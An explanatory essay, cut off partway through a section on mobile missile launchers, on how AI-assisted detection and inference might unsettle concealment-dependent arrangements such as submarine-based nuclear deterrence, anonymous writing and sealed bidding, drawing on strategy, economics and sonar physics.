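# How AI detection and inference could unsettle arrangements that depend on concealment

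## Why some rivalries depend on things staying hidden

Concealment means hiding a location, an identity, a message or an intention from a rival who would act on it. Several arrangements between rivals last only as long as concealment works. Nuclear deterrence is the best known, but anonymous political writing and competitive tendering also depend on it. Artificial intelligence matters to all of them because it makes many hidden things easier to find and some easier to hide.

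The standard examples are a submarine at sea, an unsigned pamphlet and a sealed bid. France's missile submarines are nuclear-powered and carry long-range nuclear missiles. Anyone can look up how many there are and where they dock. The navy hides only where each one goes after it dives, so that an enemy can't find and sink it at the start of a war. The writer of an unsigned pamphlet wants everyone to read the text and withholds only their name, because a government or employer that learned it could arrest or dismiss them. A firm that submits a sealed bid is open about its identity but hides its price from the other bidders until the deadline. Suppose it bids $1 million, and a rival would do the work for $900,000. If the rival learns the firm's price, it can bid $999,000 and still win, and the buyer may pay up to $99,000 more than it needed to.

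People who generally favour openness tend to accept concealment in some rivalries. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) lists national security, voter anonymity and trade secrets among the areas where societies deliberately keep people ignorant. He also distinguishes enemies, who want to do harm, from competitors, who only want to win. A competitor, such as a rival bidder, can use true information to do damage without bearing any ill will.

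How long something must stay hidden depends on what it is. A submarine keeps moving, so a navy that finds it on Monday may have lost it by Wednesday. A writer's identity needs much longer protection, because a pamphlet that was safe to publish one year can be traced to its writer ten years later, when someone has a better method. A bid needs to stay secret only until the buyer opens it. With intentions, there may be nothing to find, because a government may not have decided what it would do in a crisis. Bostrom points out that this uncertainty can be useful. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small provocation is less believable than a threat to take steps that *might* lead to one, but the second threat loses its force if the opponent can predict exactly how everyone will behave.

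An arrangement is stable here if no party gains by upsetting it. A government that cannot find its enemy's submarines gains nothing by attacking first, since the submarines would fire back. A bidder who cannot see the other prices cannot adjust its own price in response. A stable arrangement is not necessarily a good one. A price-fixing ring can be stable, and so can a dictatorship whose subjects each hide their discontent.

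### Detection and inference

A rival can uncover something hidden through detection or inference. Detection means finding it through a signal it gives off or reflects, such as sound or a radar echo. Inference means working out a hidden fact by combining pieces of data, none of which reveals it alone.

Gaps in the fitness records of crew members at the French submarine base at Île Longue, near Brest, made it possible to infer when a submarine was on patrol. Staff there hand in their phones at checkpoints, but the checks overlooked smartwatches. Crew members recorded their runs inside the base, and the watches uploaded them to Strava, a fitness app, after their owners left. *French submarine crew accidentally leak sensitive information through Strava app* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025), an account of an investigation by the newspaper Le Monde, reports that many had public profiles under their real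 names. NDTV reported that three officers' accounts went quiet on 3 February and became active again on 25 March, which dated a patrol. The French navy called the situation problematic but no major risk. That seems fair as far as the submarine's position is concerned, since the dates don't show where it was, but they would still help a rival decide when to wait outside the harbour.

In a later case, a logged run did reveal a ship's position. Le Monde compared a run that a sailor had recorded aboard a French aircraft carrier with satellite images taken about an hour later. The images showed the ship some six kilometres from the run, according to Gizmodo. But an aircraft carrier is far easier to see than a submarine, and no second source of this kind exists for a submarine that is submerged and transmitting nothing.

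AI helps detection mainly by sorting data. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world daily, and infrared sensors can pick up the heat of a reactor, which leaves analysts with more images than they can look at. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how software increasingly screens the images first. The software can find a faint signal in noisy data, but only if a sensor recorded it. This limit will matter a good deal in searches for things hidden in the ocean.

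AI improves inference by combining sources. The body preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, drawing on seismic records, low-frequency sound in the air, sound in the sea and traces of radioactive material. Allison and Herzog also report that intelligence agencies run pattern-recognition software over trade, financial and shipping records to spot illicit purchases for weapons programmes. A shipment of industrial parts that looks innocent on its own may look suspicious when linked to a bank transfer and a diverted vessel.

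AI could also make each search easier. Le Monde had to mount an investigation to compare the accounts of a few sailors at one base. A program could repeat the comparison for every public account near every naval base, and the thousandth search would take about as little effort as the second. Much concealment has always been weak. It has survived because searching was tedious and nobody had a reason to look at a particular person, and easier searching removes this protection first.

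AI can help conceal a secret weapons programme as well as detect one. Allison and Herzog represent this contest with an index that subtracts the outside world's ability to detect a programme from the programme's ability to evade detection. They start evasion at 20 and detection at 50, so the index begins at −30, in the detectors' favour. Both starting values are assumptions, not measurements. Commercial demand improves AI continuously, and a weapons programme can use the results. Detection, in their reading of the record, improves in jumps, usually after a scandal has shown that the old methods failed. The detectors' lead can therefore shrink for years before anyone acts.

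Opinion on the military balance is similarly divided. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence work may make warheads, missiles and nuclear submarines much easier to locate. The analyst Edward Geist expects AI to improve deception as well, and so to act as a "fog of war machine", a phrase reported in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. There is probably no general answer, because a truck on a road, a submarine and a writer's prose style give off different signals, and their owners have different ways to fake those signals.

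### Weapons owned and weapons left

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, published in Foreign Affairs in 1959, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that two states with nuclear weapons would not automatically deter each other. Most commentators in the late 1950s thought they more or less would. Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, discussed hiding in only a few lines, but his argument explains why it is so important to nuclear strategy.

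The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that deterrence depends on the weapons a country would have left after an attack, and Rovere had counted the weapons it had before one. Even if the ten bombers were kept at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything short of the bomb crater itself, so many missiles would be aimed at them that each bomber's chance of surviving would be about one in a million. The ten bombs would deter nobody, because they would almost certainly never leave the ground. Nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate are usually called a second-strike force. An attack meant to destroy them before their owner can use them is a counterforce attack.

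Survival was one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list, and a force has to clear all of them. It must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy a target that may be sheltered.

Buying more weapons is a poor way to clear the second hurdle, surviving an attack. By Wohlstetter's figures, a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy it on the ground cost about sixteen million. Even allowing for missiles that miss or fail, a defender would spend roughly ten times as much on each added squadron as the attacker would spend to destroy it. But the attacker has this advantage only if it knows where to aim, which is why Wohlstetter credited the Polaris submarines, then still in development, with a particular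 advantage at surviving.

Wohlstetter did not think that submarines solved the problem. They do badly at the third hurdle, because an enemy can jam long-distance radio or destroy the stations that send the order. The concealment that protects a submarine can also make it hard for headquarters to reach the crew.

Wohlstetter argued that a small chance of losing a city to retaliation may not deter a government, because it also weighs the danger of not attacking. If it expects to lose a war or to be attacked itself, it may prefer to risk retaliation. Wohlstetter noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War and had recovered. How far today's leaders would reason this way depends on their psychology as much as on weapons, so Wohlstetter's arithmetic cannot settle the question.

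In the paper's worst case, either side could destroy the other's forces by firing first. Wohlstetter compared it to a gun duel in a Western, where waiting is the most dangerous choice. It lacks what strategists call crisis stability, a situation where neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely.

### A forecast that leaves everyone worse off

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that ignorance can be worth protecting even when no enemies are involved. A smaller example than his makes the idea easier to follow.

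Two farmers know that one of their crops will fail, and each has an even chance of being the unlucky one. A good crop is worth 100 and a failed one nothing. Before the season they agree that the lucky farmer will give half to the other, so each is certain to end up with 50. Suppose a farmer's satisfaction, or utility, is the square root of what he has, which is a common way to express that a first sack of grain matters more than a tenth. Each then has a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

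Now let a perfect forecast arrive *before* they have signed. The farmer whose crop will survive no longer has any reason to share, and there is no deal. Looking ahead to the forecast, each farmer faces an even chance of √100, which is 10, and of zero:

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

Each farmer's expected utility has dropped from 7.07 to 5, although the forecast was true and the total harvest has not changed. A guaranteed 25 would also give a utility of 5, so each farmer should be willing to pay up to 25 of his 50 to keep the forecaster quiet. Hirshleifer similarly concluded that traders who dislike risk and start with different holdings would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to speak before the market opened.

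If only one farmer hears the forecast, he signs when his own crop is going to fail and finds an excuse not to when it isn't. His expected utility rises to 8.54, and his neighbour's falls to 3.54. A neighbour who suspects this does better to refuse every deal and accept an expected utility of 5. The insurance can therefore collapse on suspicion alone, even if no forecast exists.

Hirshleifer's own model, which uses claims to corn and logarithmic utility, shows why people seek such forecasts anyway. A trader who alone knows how the harvest will turn out raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if he also speculates on the news. If the same news is announced to a community of identical traders, everyone stays at 9.54. The private reward for finding out is large, so people will spend money on the search even though it has no public benefit and only redistributes wealth.

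Hirshleifer acknowledged two limits to this result. The forecast does no harm if the farmers have already signed. A warned farmer might also plant something else, and if he can save a crop worth more than about 17, the forecast leaves both farmers better off on average, even without insurance. The argument is therefore strongest where early knowledge changes who wins and little else. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's categories, uses the general term "unveiling hazard" for cases where a market or a policy depends on shared ignorance.

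### The case for openness

The secrecy that protects submarines also protects states that cheat on arms agreements. Until 1991, international inspectors in Iraq concentrated on sites the government had declared and largely missed an extensive secret nuclear weapons programme. Allison and Herzog trace the later, more intrusive inspection rules to that failure. Wohlstetter had pointed out in 1958 that if two rivals cut their arsenals to small, vulnerable forces, a few hidden weapons would give a violator an overwhelming advantage.

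Hiding also encourages the other side to assume the worst. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, many Americans feared a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles. They could not see the launch sites, so out of caution they assumed there were many missiles. A few years later, photographs from the first American spy satellites helped to show that the lead did not exist. In that case, being seen made the Soviet Union look less threatening, and the main harm from secrecy had been an American arms build-up to counter missiles that the Soviet Union had not built.

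The broadest argument against secrecy concerns power within a society. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his book *The Transparent Society*, David Brin describes two cities with cameras on every lamp post. Only the police see the footage in the first city, while any citizen in the second can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters. An officer arresting a shoplifter there takes care because strangers are watching. Brin, a physicist and novelist writing in the late 1990s, thought the cameras were coming whatever the law said, and that the remaining choice was who could look. He argued that rules against looking would end up restricting ordinary people while the powerful looked anyway.

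The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, answered that the same fact is more useful to whoever already has more power. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases and open a file on you, but you can do very little with the officer's card if you see it in return. Schneier objected to exposing everyone equally and calling the result fair, but he did not object to pointing cameras at the police. He described a murder suspect in New York whose secret recording of his own interrogation got him a better plea offer and led to perjury charges against the detective.

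Brin replied, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, that somebody has to decide who counts as powerful, and that the powerful will write the exceptions. He compared an open society to a restaurant, where diners mostly leave each other alone because anyone who leans over to eavesdrop gets caught. Paper screens between the tables, he argued, would only hide the eavesdropper. This works in a restaurant because the guests are roughly equal and a glare is enough punishment. Schneier's example of the police officer better describes what happens when a state unmasks a pamphleteer, because the writer gets nothing comparable in return when the ministers' names were already public.

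### One side exposed, or both

One-sided and mutual exposure have different outcomes, but mutual exposure is not always safer. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said in an interview with Rodriguez that a state able to find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons would have an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce. Pimpale (2026) worries about a large AI lead on one side for the same reason in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. But giving the weaker side the same ability would not restore the balance, because each side could then disarm the other by striking first, as in Wohlstetter's gun duel.

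Everyone can also see everyone in Brin's second city, but it is calm because people who are exposed can still respond. A diner who catches an eavesdropper can object, and a citizen whom the police mistreat on camera can complain the next day. A state that has lost its missiles in the first hour has no later chance to respond. Mutual exposure tends to unsettle a rivalry when whoever moves first can destroy the other side's ability to respond, and to steady it otherwise.

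When suppliers submit sealed bids, one who reads the others' prices gains at their expense and probably the buyer's. If every supplier can read every price before the deadline, none has that advantage, but the buyer has to worry about whether they will use the information to compete or to keep prices high.

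## Ballistic missile submarines

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so the cameras and radars that can find a truck on a road are of little use against a submarine a few hundred metres down. Sound carries much further, so listening is the main way to find a submarine, but modern ones make very little noise. In 2009 the British missile submarine HMS Vanguard and its French counterpart Le Triomphant collided in the Atlantic. Tom Stefanick (2025), a specialist in undersea warfare, cites the accident in *Undersea nuclear forces* as an example of how hard it has become for one submarine to detect another.

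Missile submarines are the usual answer to Wohlstetter's problem of keeping some weapons safe from a first attack. Whether AI can make them vulnerable depends on which part of the hunt for them it improves, and by how much.

### From search to attack

To sink a missile submarine, an enemy has to complete six steps and can fail at any of them. It first searches by moving sensors through an area where the boat might be. A sensor then has to detect the boat by picking its sound out of the background noise. Next, the crew or their software must classify the sound as a submarine and not a whale, a fishing boat or a decoy. In the Cold War, American aircrews practised on diesel trawlers because they sounded much like a submarine running its engines just below the surface, according to Owen Cote's history *The Third Battle*.

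The hunter still has to locate the boat. Passive sonar, which only receives sound, gives the direction of a noise but rarely its distance, so the hunter has to move and take several bearings. It then has to track the boat and destroy it with a weapon that arrives before the boat has gone too far.

Detection and classification are hard because the sea is noisy and contains very few submarines. Stefanick notes that search software may have to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a target is present. If it makes a million decisions an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in 100,000, it will report ten nonexistent submarines an hour, and somebody has to check each one. Making the software less sensitive reduces false alarms but also causes it to miss submarines with faint signals. False alarms can also line up by chance and look like a submarine's path. Above a certain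 density of false alarms, tracking software fails however much computing power it has.

A hunter who loses contact soon has to start again. A boat moving at 5 knots, or 5 nautical miles an hour, can get at most 120 nautical miles from its last known position in 24 hours. It may be anywhere in a circle of that radius:

π × 120² ≈ 45,000 square nautical miles

A day after it is located, a submarine travelling at up to 5 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 155,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of England and Wales. The area grows with the square of the time, so after two days it is four times as large. After half an hour, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile, it is only about 70 square kilometres. An attack on a whole fleet therefore needs fresh positions for every boat at about the same time.

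### The sonar equation

Engineers estimate what a passive sonar can detect with an equation in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB means ten times the power:

signal excess = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

- SL, the source level, is how loud the submarine is at a distance of one metre.
- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sensor.
- NL, the noise level, is the background noise at the sensor from waves, ships and animals.
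- AG, the array gain, is the benefit of combining many underwater microphones, which makes it possible to favour sound from one direction.
- DT, the detection threshold, is how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise before an operator or a program can report a submarine without too many false alarms.

When the signal excess is zero, the sonar has roughly an even chance of detecting the submarine. AI mainly lowers the detection threshold, because it can recognise fainter or more distorted patterns. It may also add some array gain by combining the microphones' signals better. It can't make the submarine louder or reduce the amount of sound lost in the water between the submarine and the sonar.

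Take some invented round numbers: a source level of 120, noise of 70, an array gain of 15 and a threshold of 5. The sound can then lose 60 dB on the way and still be detectable:

120 − 70 + 15 − 5 = 60

If sound spreads equally in all directions (spherical spreading), it loses 20 log₁₀ *r* decibels over *r* metres. A sensor that can detect a sound after a 60 dB loss therefore has a range of 1,000 metres. If better software lowers the detection threshold by 6 dB, the sound can lose 66 dB and still be detected, which doubles the range to about 2,000 metres. The area a fixed sensor covers quadruples, from about 3 square kilometres to about 12.5.

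Making the boat 6 dB quieter cancels the whole gain. Higher background noise can cancel it too. Stefanick reports that in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, background noise has recently risen by about 10 dB a decade as shipping has increased. By the same arithmetic, a 10 dB rise cuts the detection range by about two-thirds. In the deep part of the South China Sea, the noise can differ by a factor of 100, or 20 dB, between winter and summer. East of the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change of direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 dB.

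Sound in real seas seldom follows the spherical rule exactly. Layers of deep water can trap sound and carry it for hundreds of kilometres, so that a 6 dB gain more than doubles the detection range. Where the water is shallow and the seabed muddy, the bottom absorbs sound and the same gain extends the range by less than a factor of two.

### When the United States could follow Soviet submarines

The first contest of this kind depended on the source level, or how much noise the submarines made. During the 1950s the US Navy developed SOSUS, a network of long lines of seabed microphones. It could pick up the steady tones from the propellers and machinery of early nuclear submarines at very long distances. In 1961, arrays along the American east coast tracked one of the navy's own missile submarines, USS George Washington, across the Atlantic to the United Kingdom, according to *Cold War ASW*,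 an earlier version of Cote's history. A year later an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine passing through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

Soviet missile submarines of that period had to cross such barriers to get within missile range of the United States. *The Third Battle* describes how SOSUS detected a boat and guided an American attack submarine, a type built to hunt other vessels, to intercept it. The attack submarine then followed from behind, where the Soviet crew's sonar worked worst, sometimes for the entire patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the Soviet boat again so that it could resume the pursuit. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, as recalling that "we could do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines in port and at sea.

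For some years during the Cold War, the United States monitored much of the Soviet submarine force, and no war followed. One likely reason is that the Soviet Union kept most of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles, so sinking its submarines would not have disarmed it. Secrecy may also have helped. American crews used only passive methods to follow up SOSUS contacts, so that the Soviet navy would not learn how good the network was. A government that doesn't know its submarines are exposed has no reason to panic, although it may be in greater danger.

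The engineers behind SOSUS understood from the beginning that quieter submarines could make it largely useless. The US Navy used the network to find and fix stray noises on its own boats. The Soviet navy eventually built quieter boats and also changed where they patrolled.

### Bastions and the open ocean

The Soviet Union moved many of its ballistic missile submarines into bastions, which are seas near home where ships, aircraft and attack submarines can protect them. This tied up a large part of the Soviet fleet, according to The Diplomat's *Why China's SSBN Force Will Fall Short for the Foreseeable Future* (2019), which summarises an article Cote wrote that year. In the 1980s the US Navy sent attack submarines into the bastions, which pushed the Soviet navy to keep its best attack submarines at home and away from American ships. CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an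 End?* judges that this could not have lasted, because with dozens of quiet submarines the Soviet Union could have guarded its bastions and overwhelmed American forces elsewhere.

Russia still uses bastions, probably in the Barents and Kara Seas in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. China's missile submarines are thought to patrol the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and other waters close to its coast. American missile submarines patrol alone across tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. An enemy would struggle to find them there, so the US Navy can use its other ships for other work.

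Analysts disagree about how well China's submarines can hide. The Diplomat, following Cote, concluded that they could not reliably get within range of most of the United States without American forces detecting and tracking them. Geography supports this view, because the submarines must pass through straits near Japan and other American partners. But Stefanick cites a Chinese study of the 250-kilometre-wide Miyako Strait, which estimated that SOSUS could detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres, depending on the conditions and the type of processing. For an array towed behind a ship, the range was only 1 to 6 kilometres. Covering the strait would take many sensors. A retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough to be found reliably once a crisis began. Cote may still be right about submarines that leave home waters,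 but those that stay are harder to find than Cote's pessimism suggests.

Stefanick's main argument is that better sensors will protect submarines near home more than they threaten submarines far away. A navy in its own bastion can lay cables on the seabed, recharge underwater drones close to shore and fly aircraft overhead. It can also use active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo. An intruding attack submarine can't risk this, because others can hear the pulse from much farther away than the submarine can detect anything with it. The defender doesn't need to hide its transmitters, and its separate receivers stay silent.

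A hunter in a bastion therefore risks being found before it finds its target. In search theory, if both sides search randomly at the same time, and the defenders' sensors are three times as likely to find the hunter in any hour as the hunter is to find the missile submarine, the defenders' chance of succeeding first is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. Even after the hunter has found the missile submarine, the submarine can lead it past the defenders' sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing".

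Hunting in both countries' bastions would also leave the US Navy with far fewer attack submarines for other missions. It had 50 in 2022, and some are always in port. In a war over Taiwan, it would want them to sink invasion ships and protect aircraft carriers.

### Finding every boat

Stefanick models a campaign in which ten American attack submarines search for five missile submarines in a bastion of about 3 million square kilometres. The assumptions favour the hunters: they know which fifth of the bastion each missile submarine is in, detect everything within 10 kilometres, never have a false alarm and meet no opposition. Two hunters search each 600,000-square-kilometre region at 10 kilometres an hour.

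Sweeping every region once would take about 63 days, and if the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would find them all. But the submarines move, and may drift into water that the hunters have already checked. In a random search of this kind, the chance of having found a particular boat after time *t* is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where *T* is the time needed for one full sweep. The chance gets close to 100% but never reaches it. It takes about three sweeps, or 180 days, to reach 95% for each boat, which gives a 77% chance of finding all five. After only 60 days the chance of finding all five is about 10%.

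By the same formula, a 6 dB improvement from better software would double the hunter's range but only halve the search time, because a moving sensor would sweep a strip of sea twice as wide. The hunters would reach 95% in about 90 days, still far too slow for a surprise attack. A single hunter at the centre of one region would need a range of about 440 kilometres instead of 10 to cover the region all at once. That would take about 33 dB under spherical spreading, or about 2,000 times better sensitivity. This probably overstates the requirement, since sound can weaken less than that over long distances, but the gap is wide.

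Large fleets make the hunters' task harder. Suppose a country has ten boats at sea and an attacker wants to be 99% sure of finding them all. If each search succeeds or fails independently, the chance *p* of finding each boat must satisfy

p¹⁰ = 0.99, so p ≈ 0.999

A single submarine that escapes can still destroy many cities, so an attacker has to find all of them. If there are ten, a 90% chance of finding each one gives only a 35% chance of finding them all, and a 99% chance for each gives 90%. The attacker therefore needs a chance of about 99.9% for each submarine, which gives a 99% chance of finding all ten.

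This protection depends on the searches being independent, which they would no longer be after a scientific breakthrough. Suppose each of ten boats has a 10% risk of discovery. If the risks are independent, the chance of all ten being found is one in ten billion. If the 10% is instead the chance that a rival has secretly invented a sensor that can find every submarine, the chance of all ten being found is one in ten. Building ten more boats of the same kind wouldn't lower it. The owner would need weapons that don't rely on the sea to hide them, such as mobile launchers or bombers.

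The attacker faces a similar problem. If its new sensor has an undetected flaw, the attacker may miss all ten boats and face full retaliation. It could test the sensor on its own submarines, as the US Navy did with SOSUS, but it couldn't be certain that the results would hold for another country's.

Britain and France get little protection from numbers because each generally keeps only one missile submarine on patrol. An attacker that wants to be 99% sure of finding the whole force at sea needs a 99% chance of finding that one boat. Their safety therefore depends much more heavily on how well the boat is hidden.

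### New ways to detect a submarine

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (International Security, 2026), Eli Sanchez of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined the technologies most likely to provide a breakthrough in detecting submarines. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and that the improvement would be incremental. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

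A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, which quantum sensors can measure very precisely. Existing instruments can detect this distortion from about 1 kilometre away. Some proponents think quantum versions could do so from 6 kilometres, but the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so it is 216 times weaker there than at 1 kilometre. In the summary of an earlier study, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez concluded that quantum sensors do not address what currently limits detection. A more sensitive magnetometer also picks up more natural variation, and Stefanick says decoys would easily fool it. In his view, such sensors would be most useful for guarding a bastion.

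Satellite radar might be able to detect a submarine by its wake, even through cloud, because some of the disturbance from a moving hull can reach the surface. American and Soviet scientists worked on this from the 1970s. In a more recent Chinese simulation that Stefanick cites, radar could identify a wake in favourable conditions, but the chances fell dramatically when the object was slow or deep or the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. Sanchez judged that satellite detection would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future.

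Stefanick came to the same conclusion about lasers, which shine light into the sea and measure what comes back. China has a satellite project called Guanlan that would use one to study the upper ocean, and its scientists described it as a step towards a "transparent ocean". Stefanick estimates that a satellite in low orbit, which covers about 7,000 metres a second, would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide three times as it passed over. At one joule a pulse, that would require a 2-kilowatt laser, while laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. Clouds would still block the laser, and they cover the Taiwan Strait between 50% and nearly 80% of the time.

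New acoustic sensors fail for much the same reason as quantum ones, as the sonar equation helps to explain. If the sea's noise drowns out the submarine, a more sensitive microphone amplifies the noise along with the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same.

The Belfer Center's summary of Sanchez describes AI's improvement to sonar as real but incremental. Stefanick found that published systems work best when their designers combine neural networks with knowledge of how sound behaves in the ocean, and that they still get worse as the signal fades into the noise. They also need recordings to learn from. American submarines spent much of the Cold War collecting the sound signatures of individual Soviet boats, and a navy today would need similar recordings of the latest designs. The owner of a bastion can gather this data more easily, since its fixed sensors can record the same stretch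 of water for years and it knows which of its own vessels were there. Generative AI may also help submarines hide by producing more convincing decoy sounds.

Stefanick's paper was cleared for publication in February 2024, and AI has improved enormously since then. But Sanchez reached a similar verdict in the summer of 2026, which suggests that software quality was never the main difficulty. A stronger reason for caution is that Sanchez based his judgement of AI sonar on unclassified research, and the history of SOSUS shows how much a navy can hide about its detection methods. In the mid-1960s, anyone relying on published research would probably have thought Soviet missile submarines much safer than they were. Open evidence is useful for ruling out schemes that would break the laws of physics, but less useful for judging how close a secret programme has come to what those laws allow.

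### Drones and networks

Another hope for AI is that a navy could fill the sea with cheap drones that share what they detect, instead of relying on one sensor with an enormous range. On land, militaries already talk of "kill webs", networks that pass a target from one device to another until something can strike it. In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (September 2026), Bruce Jones and David Victor examined whether this would work underwater and concluded that the laws of physics, for now, keep the seas far from transparent. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), they think stealth, more than connectivity, will decide who has the advantage.

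The trouble is getting the drones to talk to each other. Radio barely works underwater, and a loud acoustic message may alert the submarine. Stefanick estimates how many drones it would take to follow one boat across 10 million square kilometres of open ocean. No drone has enough energy for a whole patrol, so each must hand over to another, and the handover could happen anywhere. If drones could signal over 10 kilometres, there would have to be one every 10 kilometres:

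10,000,000 ÷ (10 × 10) = 100,000 drones

More drones would be in repair or in transit. Longer-lasting batteries wouldn't reduce the number needed by much, because that number depends on how far a drone can signal without giving itself away, and 10 kilometres is already an optimistic estimate.

AI can reduce how much a drone has to send by processing sound on board and transmitting only a short report with a time, a position and an estimate of the error. But this discards information. Several drones might each receive a sound too faint to report and need to pool their raw recordings to tell that it came from a submarine. Those recordings contain far more data than the drones can quietly send, so a navy has to choose between a network that communicates little and one that detects faint submarine sounds well.

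Progress with large drones has also been slow. In *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), Jones says that "basic problems of physics" limit communication with the drones at a distance, and that the American programme has repeatedly stopped and restarted. Boeing's Orca, an extra-large underwater drone for the US Navy, is about five years late.

### Forecasts of transparent seas

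David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, is much more confident that submarines can be found. In an article published by City St George's and UK Defence Journal, he argues that AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles are eroding the protection submarines once had. He writes that by the 2030s the oceans may become as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. He expects AI to direct the search, using transmitters and receivers on ships, aircraft and uncrewed boats together to locate submarines in real time.

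The strongest part of this forecast is its reliance on active sonar. An echo doesn't depend on how much noise a submarine makes, so decades of work on quiet machinery offer little protection against it. Special coatings can absorb some of the pulse, and a boat can usually hear a transmitter in time to turn away, though this gets harder when transmitters are everywhere. The comparison with radar is weaker, because radar covers hundreds of kilometres of open sky, whereas Stefanick gives ranges of only 3.5 to 5 kilometres for one type of active sonar in the Yellow Sea. Lower frequencies can reach further. Covering a bay or a strait this way looks feasible, but covering the Pacific would require a vast number of vessels at sea, all of them visible and open to attack or jamming.

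Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes Chinese plans for a five-layer network that would track submarines continuously across several seas and oceans. An earlier plan, announced in 2017, set aside about $300 million over five years for a surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces exercising near Vladivostok shared data on water conditions and on air and sea traffic in real time. Chinese state media said the aim was to leave deep-diving submarines nowhere to hide. Sharing data in an exercise doesn't show that the two forces can find an enemy submarine that is trying to stay hidden.

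China's own missile submarines patrol those waters, and the most immediate danger is to American attack submarines that come looking for them. Britain's planned Atlantic Net, which would use uncrewed vessels and AI to listen for Russian submarines in the North Atlantic, also concentrates on waters Britain can reach easily. So far the programmes fit Stefanick's expectation that sensors will go first to waters near home. A Chinese network that could follow submarines in the middle of the Pacific would be evidence against it, and would be hard to build in secret.

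Climate change makes the forecasts even less certain. The speed of sound in water depends on temperature, so warming changes how sound bends and how far it carries, which can favour either submarines or their hunters depending on the place. Gilli and colleagues (2024), who studied submarine hunting in a warming ocean in *Climate Change and Military Power*, point out that governments have a large stake in whether the seas become transparent. If they did, countries that rely on diesel-electric submarines to defend their coasts would lose out along with the nuclear powers. New submarine projects take decades to complete, and boats that navies are ordering now could be obsolete before the end of their service lives.

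## Mobile missile launchers and decoys

A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries a nuclear missile and survives by moving and hiding. Russia, China and North Korea all have them. A launcher on an open road is much easier to spot than a submarine, but it can hide under trees, in a tunnel or among thousands of similar-looking lorries.

AI may help a rival find launchers in satellite images and link one sighting to the next. It may also help the launchers' owner produce false sightings.

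### How a launcher uses its mobility

In peacetime, launchers usually stay in garrisons, which rivals have photographed many times. In a crisis, they can disperse along public or military roads and stop under cover. They seldom travel alone. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes a convoy with a mobile command centre, a fuel tanker, a supply vehicle with a field kitchen and at least one security vehicle. The Soviet SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons, so it could use only certain roads.

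In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, the Chinese arms control specialist Li Bin (2007) used published photographs to estimate that China's DF-31 launcher was 18 metres long and weighed about 56 tonnes with its missile, roughly the most that Chinese rules allowed on ordinary roads. Li inferred that the designers may have accepted a shorter range and a smaller warhead so that the launcher could use those roads.

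A country can keep its mobile launchers driving throughout a crisis, so that each has moved before a warhead arrives. It can also relocate them occasionally in peacetime, under cloud cover, and hide them at new sites. Li preferred relocation, partly because the nuclear warheads could stay in secure storage until the crews needed them.

### Outrunning a warhead

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher, which then drives off at 60 km/h. After 15 minutes it is at most 15 kilometres away, and after an hour at most 60. It could be anywhere within these areas:

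π × 15² ≈ 700 square kilometres

π × 60² ≈ 11,000 square kilometres

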